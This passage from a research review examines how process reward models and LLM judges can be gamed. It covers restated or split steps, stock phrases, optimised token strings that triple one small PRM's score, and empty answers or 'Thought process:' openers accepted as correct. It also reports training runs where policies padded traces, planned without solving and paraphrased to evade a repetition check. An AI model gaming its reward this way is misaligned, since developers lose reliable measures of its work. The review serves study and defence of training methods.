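where σ_S is the standard deviation of the original scores and σ_η that of the changes. They apply this mainly to reordering. For restatement, a fall from 0.381 to 0.253 would require changes with a standard deviation about 1.13 times that of the original scores, which is a lot of noise from a few added sentences. The assumption also fits restatement poorly, because averaging in similar restatements raises low scores and lowers high ones. Some of the loss may therefore come from wrong traces gaining on right ones. The researchers show this pattern for reordering, where the scores of corrupted traces drifted upwards while those of correct traces stayed roughly in place, but they do not give the same breakdown for restatement.

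They also inserted neutral filler into Math-Shepherd's traces to check whether any added text would have the same effect. The correlation fell by 0.012, less than a tenth of the drop from restatement, so the content of the restatements seems to matter as well as the extra length. The paper calls the filler's effect statistically insignificant, but its stated range of ±0.005 excludes zero, so the effect is better described as small. This control is weak evidence about whether a policy could raise its score with filler, because it covers one PRM and has no score-inflation rate. The paper doesn't give the filler's wording or say whether it added as many steps as the restatements did.

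### What the 10% threshold counts

A relative threshold is much easier for low-scoring traces to cross. If an edit adds two restatements to a four-step trace and the other steps keep their scores, the trace's average rises by a third of the gap between the restatements' average score and the original average. The rise exceeds 10% only if the restatements score more than 1.3 times the original average. For a trace that averages 0.3, a score of 0.4 is enough. A trace that averages 0.7 needs restatements that score above 0.91, and a trace that averages more than about 0.77 can't cross the threshold because the restatements would have to score above the maximum of 1.

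The score-inflation rate thus depends partly on how many low scores a PRM gives. Half of the original traces contained a deliberate mistake, so a PRM that scores mistakes low has more traces that can easily cross the threshold. Wrong traces may account for much of Qwen's 47.6%, although the paper doesn't break the rate down by correctness. If so, the inflation would still be a problem in training, where higher scores for wrong traces are the main danger, but restating steps would do less to raise the scores of a policy whose traces already score well.

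The size of the effect also depends on how many restatements the edit adds, which the paper does not report. Qwen's correlation fell more on GSM8K (by 0.108) than over the whole set (by 0.089). The researchers attribute this to GSM8K's shorter traces, where each inserted step has more weight in the average.

The templates were fixed, but a policy in training could try many phrasings and keep those that score best, so it might gain more than the table shows. Every trace came from mathematics, so the rates may not hold for code or ordinary argument.

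The rates also apply only when step scores are averaged. Math-Shepherd was trained on Monte Carlo estimates, and for PRMs trained this way, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* favours using only the last step's score. A restatement in the middle of a trace could then affect the result only by changing how the PRM scores the final step.

### Whether PRMs notice redundant steps

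A restatement can raise an average only if the PRM gives it a good score. Song and colleagues ran a related test, in which scorers had to pick out redundant steps. They took correct solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled each step, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o add unnecessary steps. The resulting 758 traces had about 15 steps each, of which two on average were redundant.

The measure combines success at finding flawed steps with success at accepting sound ones, and random guessing scores 50. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 56.4, Qwen's 49.0, RLHFlow's 46.4 and Math-Shepherd's 44.0, while human annotators scored 80.2. Four commercial models prompted as critics averaged 64.6. Most of these PRMs therefore did no better than chance at telling redundant steps from necessary ones, so a restatement could score about as well as an ordinary step and raise the average score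 of a weak trace.

A PRM that judges only correctness is arguably right to pass a true but unnecessary step. This becomes a problem when developers average its scores and treat the result as a measure of the whole trace's quality. A PRM's failure to notice redundancy also doesn't predict how much its scores will inflate. Qwen and RLHFlow are less than three points apart on this test, but their score-inflation rates are 47.6% and 1.9%.

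### Why added words barely moved scores in another test

In March 2026 Tiwari and colleagues published results that seem to contradict the inflation figures. They built a test set called PRM-BiasBench from ProcessBench, a collection of traces in which people had marked the errors. They used GPT-4o to edit the traces in eight ways and then to check that each edit had its intended effect. Four of the edits kept the meaning, and the other four changed the question or the reasoning so that a good PRM should give a lower score. The table shows the average change in score for the four edits that kept the meaning and one of the others, with standard deviations in brackets.

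| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering inside a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |

The last row shows that an edit could change both PRMs' scores substantially, so the small changes in the rows above were not due to generally unresponsive scores. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have largely overcome the preference for length and style that earlier researchers found in whole-answer scorers. Their procedure may have made the changes look smaller than they were, because people reviewed only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5 and removed those with other faults.

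The contradiction arises partly because the teams measured different things. Math-Shepherd's average change under restatement, −0.027, is almost the same as Skywork's −0.03 with more words, yet 22.4% of Math-Shepherd's traces became inflated. Many traces can therefore gain a lot even when the average change is small. Qwen's narrow spread limits how many such gains are possible. With a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, at most about a tenth of its traces can have gained 0.05 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. A trace that started at 0.5 or higher would need at least that gain to count as inflated, so only traces that started lower could have become inflated in large numbers.

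The two teams also add words in different places. The printed example of added wordiness expands a short division into two sentences within one numbered step. The number of scores stays the same, so the result can change only if the PRM rates the longer step differently. A restatement written as a new step gets its own score, which can raise the average even if the original steps' scores don't change.

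The rules for combining step scores also differ. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum and the last score for Qwen and Skywork. In the previous section's four-step example, restatements in the middle raised the mean but changed neither of these, so these PRMs might have seemed just as stable if the edit had added whole steps.

Both explanations are inferences from the formulas and the design of the tests. I found no study that adds the same words to the same traces, once inside existing steps and once as new steps, and scores both versions under each rule. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would suit such a study because both teams tested it. The Skywork results are harder to compare because Shihab and colleagues name an 8-billion-parameter version.

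A third experiment makes the first explanation less convincing. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened steps by either duplicating their text or having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them with more words. The rewriting prompt told the model not to split or add steps and to leave any mistakes unchanged. In a manual check of 300 rewritten pairs, 95.3% kept their meaning. The longer steps consistently scored higher, although the number of steps had not changed. Duplicating a step's text restates it without adding a boundary, so new boundaries may not be necessary to inflate scores.

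Zheng and colleagues plot this effect without giving an average change, so its size is hard to compare with the figures above. The plot's caption doesn't name the PRM, but their selection test includes Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with the same minimum rule that Tiwari and colleagues used for it. For each question, the PRM chose from eight original solutions and eight lengthened copies. On MATH-500 problems, with solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a correction for length reduced the average length of the chosen solutions from 595 to 331 and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 49.0%. Because the correction includes a direct penalty on length, the higher accuracy is better evidence than the shorter solutions that length had been distorting some of the choices.

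Other scorers have the opposite bias. GPT-5-mini, the rater in *LUCID*, judged steps of more than 200 characters correct about 30 percentage points less often than they actually were correct. Some of that gap arises because long steps tend to come late in a trace, where GPT-5-mini underrated steps in general.

### Moving the step boundaries

A clean test of step fragmentation would keep every word of a trace, change only where the steps begin and end, and score both versions with the same PRM. We found no such test, though one may exist. The restatement results don't isolate the effect of splitting, because restating adds text as well as boundaries.

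PRM training gives a reason to expect some effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training compares the PRM's output with a label only at step boundaries, such as newline tokens. In the jar trace, the PRM would normally score "a = 2 × 3 = 6" after the 6. If the policy puts a line break after "a = 2 × 3", the PRM also has to score an unfinished calculation, which may be rare in its training data.

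Such a fragment could score high or low. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that PRMs sometimes penalise valid partial steps because the cut falls at an awkward point. If so, splitting steps could lower a policy's reward. The survey presents this penalty as a problem with current methods of dividing traces into steps, but does not measure it.

By contrast, a common way of labelling steps can reward splitting when the step scores are averaged. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing form of Monte Carlo label, in which a step gets a 1 if any continuation from it reaches the right answer and a 0 if none does. The first half of a wrong step can therefore get a 1 if the mistake comes in the second half and some continuation avoids it. Suppose a PRM has learned these labels perfectly and gives a four-step trace 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the policy splits the last step just before its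 mistake, the scores become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the mean rises from 0.75 to 0.80. If it also divides the correct part of that step into three pieces, the mean reaches 0.857, which is 14% above the original for the same wrong answer. The minimum, product and last score all remain at 0.

A test of step splitting that only multiplies the step scores together could therefore miss a weakness that appears when they are averaged. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early study of process reward models, used multiplication.

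Researchers have changed how they cut traces, but for other purposes. *PRPO* (2026) avoids markers such as the word "Step" because they work poorly with models that do not write them consistently. It cuts at a set number of the largest jumps in the model's uncertainty about the next token, keeping the cuts a minimum distance apart. A PRM trained on line breaks may then have to score unfamiliar segments. *AdaptiveStep* cuts where the model's confidence is low and trains a new PRM on the resulting steps. Comparing that PRM with an older one would not isolate the effect of the boundaries, because the training has changed too.

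The closest evidence on step splitting comes from a training run in *ScalePRM* (2025), where a reward that included the average step score led models to break simple operations into too many sub-steps.

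## Adding connectives and stock reasoning phrases

Adding connectives doesn't add steps, so it raises the reward only if the scorer rates a step higher with the added words. Two experiments on PRMs give very different impressions of how easily that happens. In one, researchers put stock phrases before ordinary steps, and the scores changed little. In the other, researchers searched for the tokens that would most raise a small PRM's score and found sequences of connectives and formatting tokens that tripled it.

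### Confident phrases in front of each step

The first experiment is part of the stress test that also measured restatement. Shihab and colleagues prefixed every step with one of seven phrases, chosen at random: "Clearly", "Obviously", "Trivially", "By definition", "By a well-known result", "Without loss of generality" and "It is immediate that". As before, they averaged the step scores.

| Scorer | Correlation drop | Score-inflation rate |
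|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.020 | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.015 | 13.9% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.011 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.010 | 8.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.002 | 2.8% |
| Llama-3 critic | 0.006 | not given |

For most of these models, the phrases had much less effect than restatement. Skywork is a partial exception, because the phrases inflated almost as many of its traces as restatement did (11.8%). On Math-Shepherd, the drop of 0.011 is no larger than the 0.012 that neutral filler caused, so the confident wording itself may have had no effect. These results fit a figure caption in *EST-PRM*, which calls the phrases "weak and largely ineffective", better than they fit the paper's abstract, which says the phrases distort the calibration of rewards.

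A weak average effect could still matter in training. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.003, but 6.5% of its traces gained more than 10%. A policy could learn which phrases raise the score and which steps to put them before, rather than putting a random phrase before every step.

These phrases also only resemble connectives. "Clearly" signals that a claim needs no argument, while "therefore" signals that earlier lines support it. "It is immediate that" comes closest to a connective. Because the researchers drew the phrases at random, some don't fit the step. Their printed example includes "By definition, b = 5 − 1 = 4", although b equals 4 by subtraction, not by definition. Annotators still judged the reasoning valid in 98.9% of the edited traces they checked, so they evidently didn't treat the phrases as part of the reasoning. If a PRM rewards phrases that fit and penalises those that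 don't, a random mixture could hide both effects.

### Tokens chosen for one scorer

To test the worst case, Tiwari and colleagues searched for sequences of 1, 50 or 100 tokens that raised a PRM's score on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They then added the same tokens to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which they had not used in the search. The table shows the average scores on this second set.

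| PRM | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The sequences that worked on the smallest model typically consisted of formatting tokens and mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Tiwari and colleagues don't give the proportions and didn't test the connectors alone, so the formatting tokens may account for part of the gain.

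Eight traces is a very small sample, but the result for the smallest model doesn't depend on one or two unusual cases. No score can exceed 1, so for eight scores to average 0.924, at least seven must be 0.69 or higher. The larger Skywork model's best gain, 0.070, could however come from a change of 0.56 on a single trace, and with one added token its average fell by 0.059. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one small PRM can be fooled, but it shows very little about how far the larger one can be.

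Tiwari and colleagues found that random token sequences gave the small model low, scattered scores, so the added length alone doesn't explain the gain from the optimised sequence. By their measure, the region of high scores around the optimised 100-token sequence was 2.2 times as large as the one around a random sequence. A sequence therefore wouldn't have to match the optimised one exactly to score well.

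They suggest that this PRM works as a "fluency-weighted pattern matcher". The evidence supports "pattern matcher" better than "fluency-weighted". A hundred connectors and formatting tokens in a row are not fluent text, so the model seems to have responded to particular tokens whether or not they formed a readable sentence.

### Why both results can hold

The main difference is that Shihab and colleagues fixed their seven phrases in advance, while Tiwari and colleagues chose tokens by their effect on the scorer. Suppose a thousand candidate words each change a score by a random amount that averages zero. Seven words picked at random would probably have little combined effect, but the effect of the best word would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. A search that picks the best word at each of a hundred positions can turn many small gains into a large one.

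The amount of added text matters too. One optimised token raised the small Skywork model's score by only 0.030, close to the effect of a stock phrase. Most of the gain came with the longer sequences.

The rule for combining step scores made the strong result stronger. For Skywork, only the last score counted, and the tokens came at the end, where they could affect it. Shihab and colleagues used the mean, which would rise by only 0.062 if a ten-step trace's last score rose from 0.305 to 0.924 and the other nine stayed the same. Neither team tried the seven phrases on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so part of the contrast may come from the choice of PRM.

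A policy in training falls between these two cases. Unlike the fixed phrases, its wording can adapt to whatever scores well. But it receives only scores, whereas the token search used the PRM's internals, and the usual penalty for moving far from an earlier copy of the policy discourages text as strange as a hundred stray connectors. Tiwari and colleagues present their optimised sequences as a worst-case bound, not as natural output.

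### What a PRM might be responding to

Connectives may score well because a PRM's score depends more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it answers the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the scorer's input. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM picked one. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions across four benchmarks.

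| What the PRM saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and the full solution | 67.4% |
| The solution without the question | 67.2% |
| The question and the second half of the steps | 66.4% |
| The question and the first half of the steps | 64.5% |
| The solution with a different problem's question | 64.7% |

Without a process reward model (PRM), the model's accuracy was 64.4%. Hiding the question from the PRM barely reduced accuracy, while hiding the second half of the solution removed nearly all of the PRM's benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence more than whether the reasoning solves the problem.

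Their results for another scorer are less clear. When RLHFlow's whole-answer scorer chose among eight solutions by a small Llama model, accuracy was 35.2% with the full input. Removing the question from the input lowered accuracy to 32.2%, about as much as removing the first half of the steps (32.2%) or the second half (32.6%). Giving the scorer the wrong question lowered it to 24.0%, below the 24.8% the model reached without any scorer.

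The study gives a reason to suspect that added connectives affect scores, but it didn't test this. Coherence can depend on content as well as wording. When Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, GSM8K scores changed more than when the question was missing or came from another problem. The scorer thus reacts to mismatched numbers, which adding a word like "therefore" can't fix.

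Training data could also link connectives with success. For example, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, generated solutions with a prompt that told the model to write "Therefore, the answer is" before its final result. The phrase would then appear in solutions that reached an answer and be missing from those that broke off early. A PRM trained on such solutions could learn to treat "therefore" as a sign of a finished solution. This is a conjecture about PRMs in general, because Zhao and colleagues used the solutions to compare judges, not to train a PRM.

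### The missing test of "therefore"

A brief literature search found no experiment that adds or removes only "therefore", "thus" or "because" in a trace and scores both versions, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from edits that changed connectives along with other words. Tiwari and colleagues give an example of reordering inside a step, in which the original links two statements with "so" and the edited version reverses them and links them with "since". Their example of added wordiness includes "in order to" and "This yields". Average scores barely changed after either kind of edit, which suggests that the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs they tested are not very sensitive to ordinary changes of connective. The researchers did not make these edits for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was the easiest to fool with optimised tokens.

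Such a test would also need to compare accurate connectives, such as "Therefore a + b = 10" in the jar trace, with inaccurate ones, such as "Hence b = 4". If a PRM gave both steps the same bonus, it would be rewarding the connective itself. If it rewarded the first and penalised the second, it would be checking the inference, and padding with connectives wouldn't raise the reward.

Tiwari and colleagues tested PRMs on another kind of unsupported claim by inserting false assumptions into traces, for example that two numbers were both greater than 20. Qwen's score fell by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork model's fell by only 0.15. A PRM that lowers its score so little for an invented assumption seems unlikely to penalise a misplaced "hence", which is a subtler fault.

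*Not X, but When* (2026) studies a contrast construction that language models overuse in Mandarin. It uses five reward models to compare original answers with versions that reorder the construction or keep only its affirmative half. The same method would suit connectives, although these reward models score whole answers, not steps. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tests what language models infer about unfamiliar things from the connectives around them, and cites earlier work on whether models are sensitive to misused connectives. Neither question is about rewards, but a scorer would need to be sensitive to misuse to distinguish padding from argument.

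### Reasoning openers and language-model judges

The most striking results for stock phrases come from a different kind of scorer, a language model used as a judge. Developers can use one when a program can't compare an answer with the reference solution because the two may be worded differently. The judge receives the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, and outputs yes or no. This is meant to be an outcome reward, so the form of the reasoning shouldn't affect it.

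Zhao and colleagues gave judges ten responses that contained no answer. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark. Others were reasoning openers, phrases that announce a solution without starting one. The table lists four of the responses and how often each judge accepted each one as correct on 5,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
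|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.4% | 91.7% | 88.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7% | 53.6% | 23.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 10.0% | 22.3% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 27.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 10.8% | 15.2% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer models. Measuring a preference for the language of reasoning also requires comparing these rates with those for a blank space, which several judges accepted at least as often as an opener. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 17.9% and "Thought process:" 82.3% of the time, but LLaMA3-70B and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted both openers less often than a blank space on MATH.

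Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own answer instead of the policy's. As a partial check, they left the question out of the judge's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate across all ten responses fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of more general questions. If the explanation is right, many of these errors occur because the judge gives too little weight to the response, not because it favors the phrases.

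Small changes in wording still mattered. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" 36.6% of the time and "The solution" 7.6% of the time. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." half the time. Zhao and colleagues found these variants by searching for text similar to the openers they already knew, so a policy would have many phrases available.

The researchers had first noticed the problem in a training run, when a Qwen2.5-7B policy with Qwen2.5-72B as its judge began writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens. When they later tested the policy on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all its responses. This failure is more extreme than connective padding because the policy dropped its reasoning and kept the opener, rather than adding words to the reasoning.

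A policy may not need the opener. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, includes a study in which the policy found the judge's errors by itself. Training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed for five of ten random seeds on MATH, and 88% of the responses that the judge wrongly accepted were empty.

### Training judges to reject openers

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on examples of the problem. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. They added these to 160,000 existing examples and used the combined set to train two judges, called Master-RMs. Over five benchmarks, the smaller judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and never more than 2.9% of the time for any response on any benchmark. On a sample of 500 ordinary solutions,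 its agreement with human graders matched GPT-4o's.

Much of that resistance came from the original examples. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average rate of 12.6%. Training it on the 160,000 examples alone lowered the rate to 1.1%, although some of that improvement may come from a different prompt. The added sentences mattered most in the worst cases. On general questions, they cut acceptance of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%, and of "Let's solve this problem step by step." from 8.8% to zero.

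Asking the judge to reason before answering and taking the majority of five votes was less reliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The successful fix covers only phrases that open a solution. "Therefore" was not among the ten responses, and it usually comes later in a solution. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work the phrases that appear near the end, such as those that signal reflection or self-checking.

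## Training against learned step scorers

Editing a finished trace shows which changes a scorer would reward, but in training the policy has to find a change that raises its score. In most of the published runs, it found a cruder method than restating a line, such as writing a string of empty steps, giving a plan without carrying it out, or replacing the solution with one stock sentence.

### An early run with step scores

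In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics questions. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO compares each attempt's reward with a second network's prediction of it, whereas GRPO uses other attempts at the same question for comparison. The PRM started from the same Qwen model and learned from all-or-nothing Monte Carlo labels, which were based on eight continuations that a larger Qwen model wrote from each step.

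A right answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score, which could not exceed 1. Six steps that scored 0.9 each earned 5.4 points, more than a right answer. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always picks its most probable next token. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% |
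| Right answers and a whole-answer scorer | 30.57% |
| Right answers and raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Right answers and normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% |
| Right answers and normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% |

After one epoch of training with raw step scores, the policy answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as it had before. Its traces had also become much longer, with many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the policy wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve" as separate steps, without giving a pattern, a formula or a number. The PRM scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98. Steps much later in the trace consisted of an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because even these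 scores were positive, every extra step raised the total, which reached 146.42.

Gao and colleagues describe this behaviour as repeating correct but unnecessary steps, though the trace they print contains short, empty steps and no copies. They tested literal copies separately, by editing a solution to one word problem by hand. They added steps such as "Step done." to the end, copied a middle step several times, or copied the final sentence. Adding up the raw scores put the traces with added end steps or copied middle steps far above the original solution. Subtracting a constant for each step, or dividing the total by the number of steps, could still leave a padded trace ahead.

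### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, which developers can use separately or together. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step score r_k and discards anything above zero:

clipped reward of step k = min(r_k − η, 0)

Clip gives a step zero reward if it scores at least η, and otherwise a penalty equal to the shortfall. With η set to 0.7, the earlier four-step example, with scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, gets rewards of 0, −0.3, 0 and 0. Restatements that score 0.95 add nothing to the total. Restatements that score below 0.7 lower it, which fits the hand-made traces, where the total fell as the number of repeats grew. However, Clip does not stop fragmentation. If the policy splits the weak step into two that score 0.7 and 0.6, the total rises from −0.3 to −0.1.

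Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one. For a trace of K steps,

- step k earns r_k − r_(k+1) if k is less than K − 1,
- step K − 1 earns r_(K−1),
- step K earns 0, because the reward for a right answer already covers it.

The example's rewards become 0.5, −0.5, 0.9 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the other scores cancel. If the policy inserts two restatements after the third step, the six rewards are 0.5, −0.5, −0.05, 0, 0.95 and 0, which again add up to 0.9.

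Restating can still be rewarded even though the total is fixed. Training credits a step with its own reward and all later ones, which under Delta add up to the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer. The two restatements, which score 0.95 each, therefore get slightly more credit than a sound step that scores 0.9. They no longer raise the credit of earlier steps, whereas under the raw sum they would have raised the first step's credit from 3.0 to 4.9. Delta removes the incentive to lengthen the trace, but it can leave a small preference for whatever kind of step scores well.

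In the same experiment, accuracy was 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both. Across six Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using both changed accuracy on MATH by −0.42 to +0.86 percentage points compared with rewarding right answers alone. The gains were more consistent, at 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers at random. The repairs clearly stopped the damage, but the evidence that the repaired step scores taught the models anything extra is weaker, because most of the differences are small and the tables give no error ranges.

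### Why a sum favours planning over solving

Normalising the scores had only postponed the decline, so the size of the scores was not the whole problem. Cheng and colleagues explain how summing step scores can make one kind of step more likely and another less likely, even when the PRM's scores are sensible for every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, and used it to score a nine-step answer to a question about rotating a complex number. The first three steps set out an approach, and the other six carried it out with several mistakes. The table's third column gives each step's credit under the usual rule, which sums the step's score and all later scores. The last column gives its credit under Cheng and colleagues' alternative.

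| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
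| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training would make all three planning steps more probable and all six solving steps less probable, including step 4, which scored 0.90 but receives negative credit because mistakes follow it. The policy could also raise its total from 2.54 to 2.71 by stopping after the third step. Over many questions, the policy learns to plan without solving, because plans contain little that can be wrong and solving risks negative scores.

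The alternative is the core of a method that Cheng and colleagues call PURE. It uses the minimum rule. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps receive nothing. To put this into existing training code, they multiply each score r_i by a weight:

new reward of step i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the lowest scores. Lowering the temperature T increases this concentration until only the worst step counts. The table uses T = 1, which only loosely approximates that limit. Even so, every step of the faulty answer becomes less probable, and the probability falls most at step 5, where the first mistake occurs. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1. At that temperature, the same formula would give the first five steps about −0.66 each, steps 6 and 7 about −0.58, and the last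 two almost nothing.

They compared the rules in training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 8,000 MATH problems. With the sum, training collapsed at policy update 25. By update 80, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, below the model's 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

### Three failures in the PURE experiments

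The policy's first failure, which the sum encourages, was to plan without solving. Asked to add three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven headed steps, ending with "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value". It named some possibly useful identities but never substituted a number or gave an answer. Gao's policy had done something similar with "Establish formula" and "Solve", but this plan is detailed enough to look useful. Cheng and colleagues point out that learning a rewarded pattern isn't always harmful, since habits such as checking earlier work can improve reasoning.

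Another failure came from the baseline, the amount that training subtracts from a reward to judge whether an attempt did better than usual. One version subtracted the average step reward of the other answers in the group once for every step, so when that average was positive, answers with more steps lost more. For example, if two answers each have a total step reward of 0.6 and the average is 0.2, a one-step answer ends up with 0.4 and a three-step answer with 0. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that marked the ends of steps. In the printed example, it wrote a whole geometry solution as one block and got √545 for a length that is actually 30, and the PRM could no longer locate the mistake. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by applying the baseline to tokens and dividing by the maximum response length, so that the number of steps no longer affected the baseline.

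The most persistent failure was an answer with no reasoning at all. The policy wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing, and the PRM scored this highly. This kind of PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect whether a solution follows. The minimum rule doesn't help, because with only one step, the minimum is that step's high score. Cheng and colleagues observed this in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B it began at update 270, when the step rewards rose sharply and the share of correct answers fell.

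### Checking a tenth of the answers

Cheng and colleagues remedied the empty answers by rewarding the policy for matching the correct answer on about 800 of the 8,000 problems, while the PRM scored the steps on every problem. An empty answer could still get a high score from the PRM, but on about one problem in ten it missed the reward for a correct answer. The table gives the average accuracy over five benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

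| Policy | PRM only | Right answers only | PRM and a tenth of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The paper reports 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM alone, but the five scores it gives average 48.3%. The mixed reward did best for all three policies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, most of the lead comes from AMC23, a competition set of 40 problems on which the mixed run scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed run averaged 46.0%, and the other two averaged 45.4% and 45.3%. Stability is therefore a stronger argument for mixing than the five-point gain. Another argument is that the mixed run needed answers to only a tenth of the problems. Both runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many updates to reach a given accuracy on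 MATH-500 as the run that rewarded only right answers.

Selecting the best checkpoint makes a run that later collapses look more successful than it was. A developer without correct answers to check against would not know when to stop training, because the process reward model's (PRM's) scores keep rising during the collapse.

The mixed reward could still fail if the step scores were weighted too heavily. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at update 365 and accuracy fell sharply. Wrong answers had been growing longer and more repetitive for some time without causing trouble. At update 361, long and highly repetitive answers first appeared among those that the checking program marked as right, and the policy then received positive rewards for repetition.

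Cheng and colleagues measured repetition by looking for long stretches of identical text within an answer. They gave repetitive right answers a reward of 0 instead of 1, but this didn't prevent the collapse. The policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the measure missed. This is the clearest example in these runs of a policy evading a check by paraphrasing instead of copying. The minimum rule gives no extra reward for a restatement that leaves the lowest score unchanged, so the step scores don't directly explain why the repetition began. It spread because the checking program checked only the final answer and the PRM did not penalise a pattern missing from its training data.

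### High scores on problems the policy couldn't solve

In 2026 Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct policies on questions from the 2024 AIME, with PRM scores as the only reward. The scores came from two of the PRMs used in their search for score-raising tokens.

When a policy was trained against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, its average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%. It produced elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues later rephrased such solutions and attributed 43% of the gain in reward to style. The training run doesn't show which features of style mattered. Connectives may have, since optimised strings containing "Therefore" and "Thus" had inflated the same PRM's scores, but the researchers don't report how often connectives appeared before and after training.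 Extra steps alone would not have raised the reward, because only the last step's score counted.

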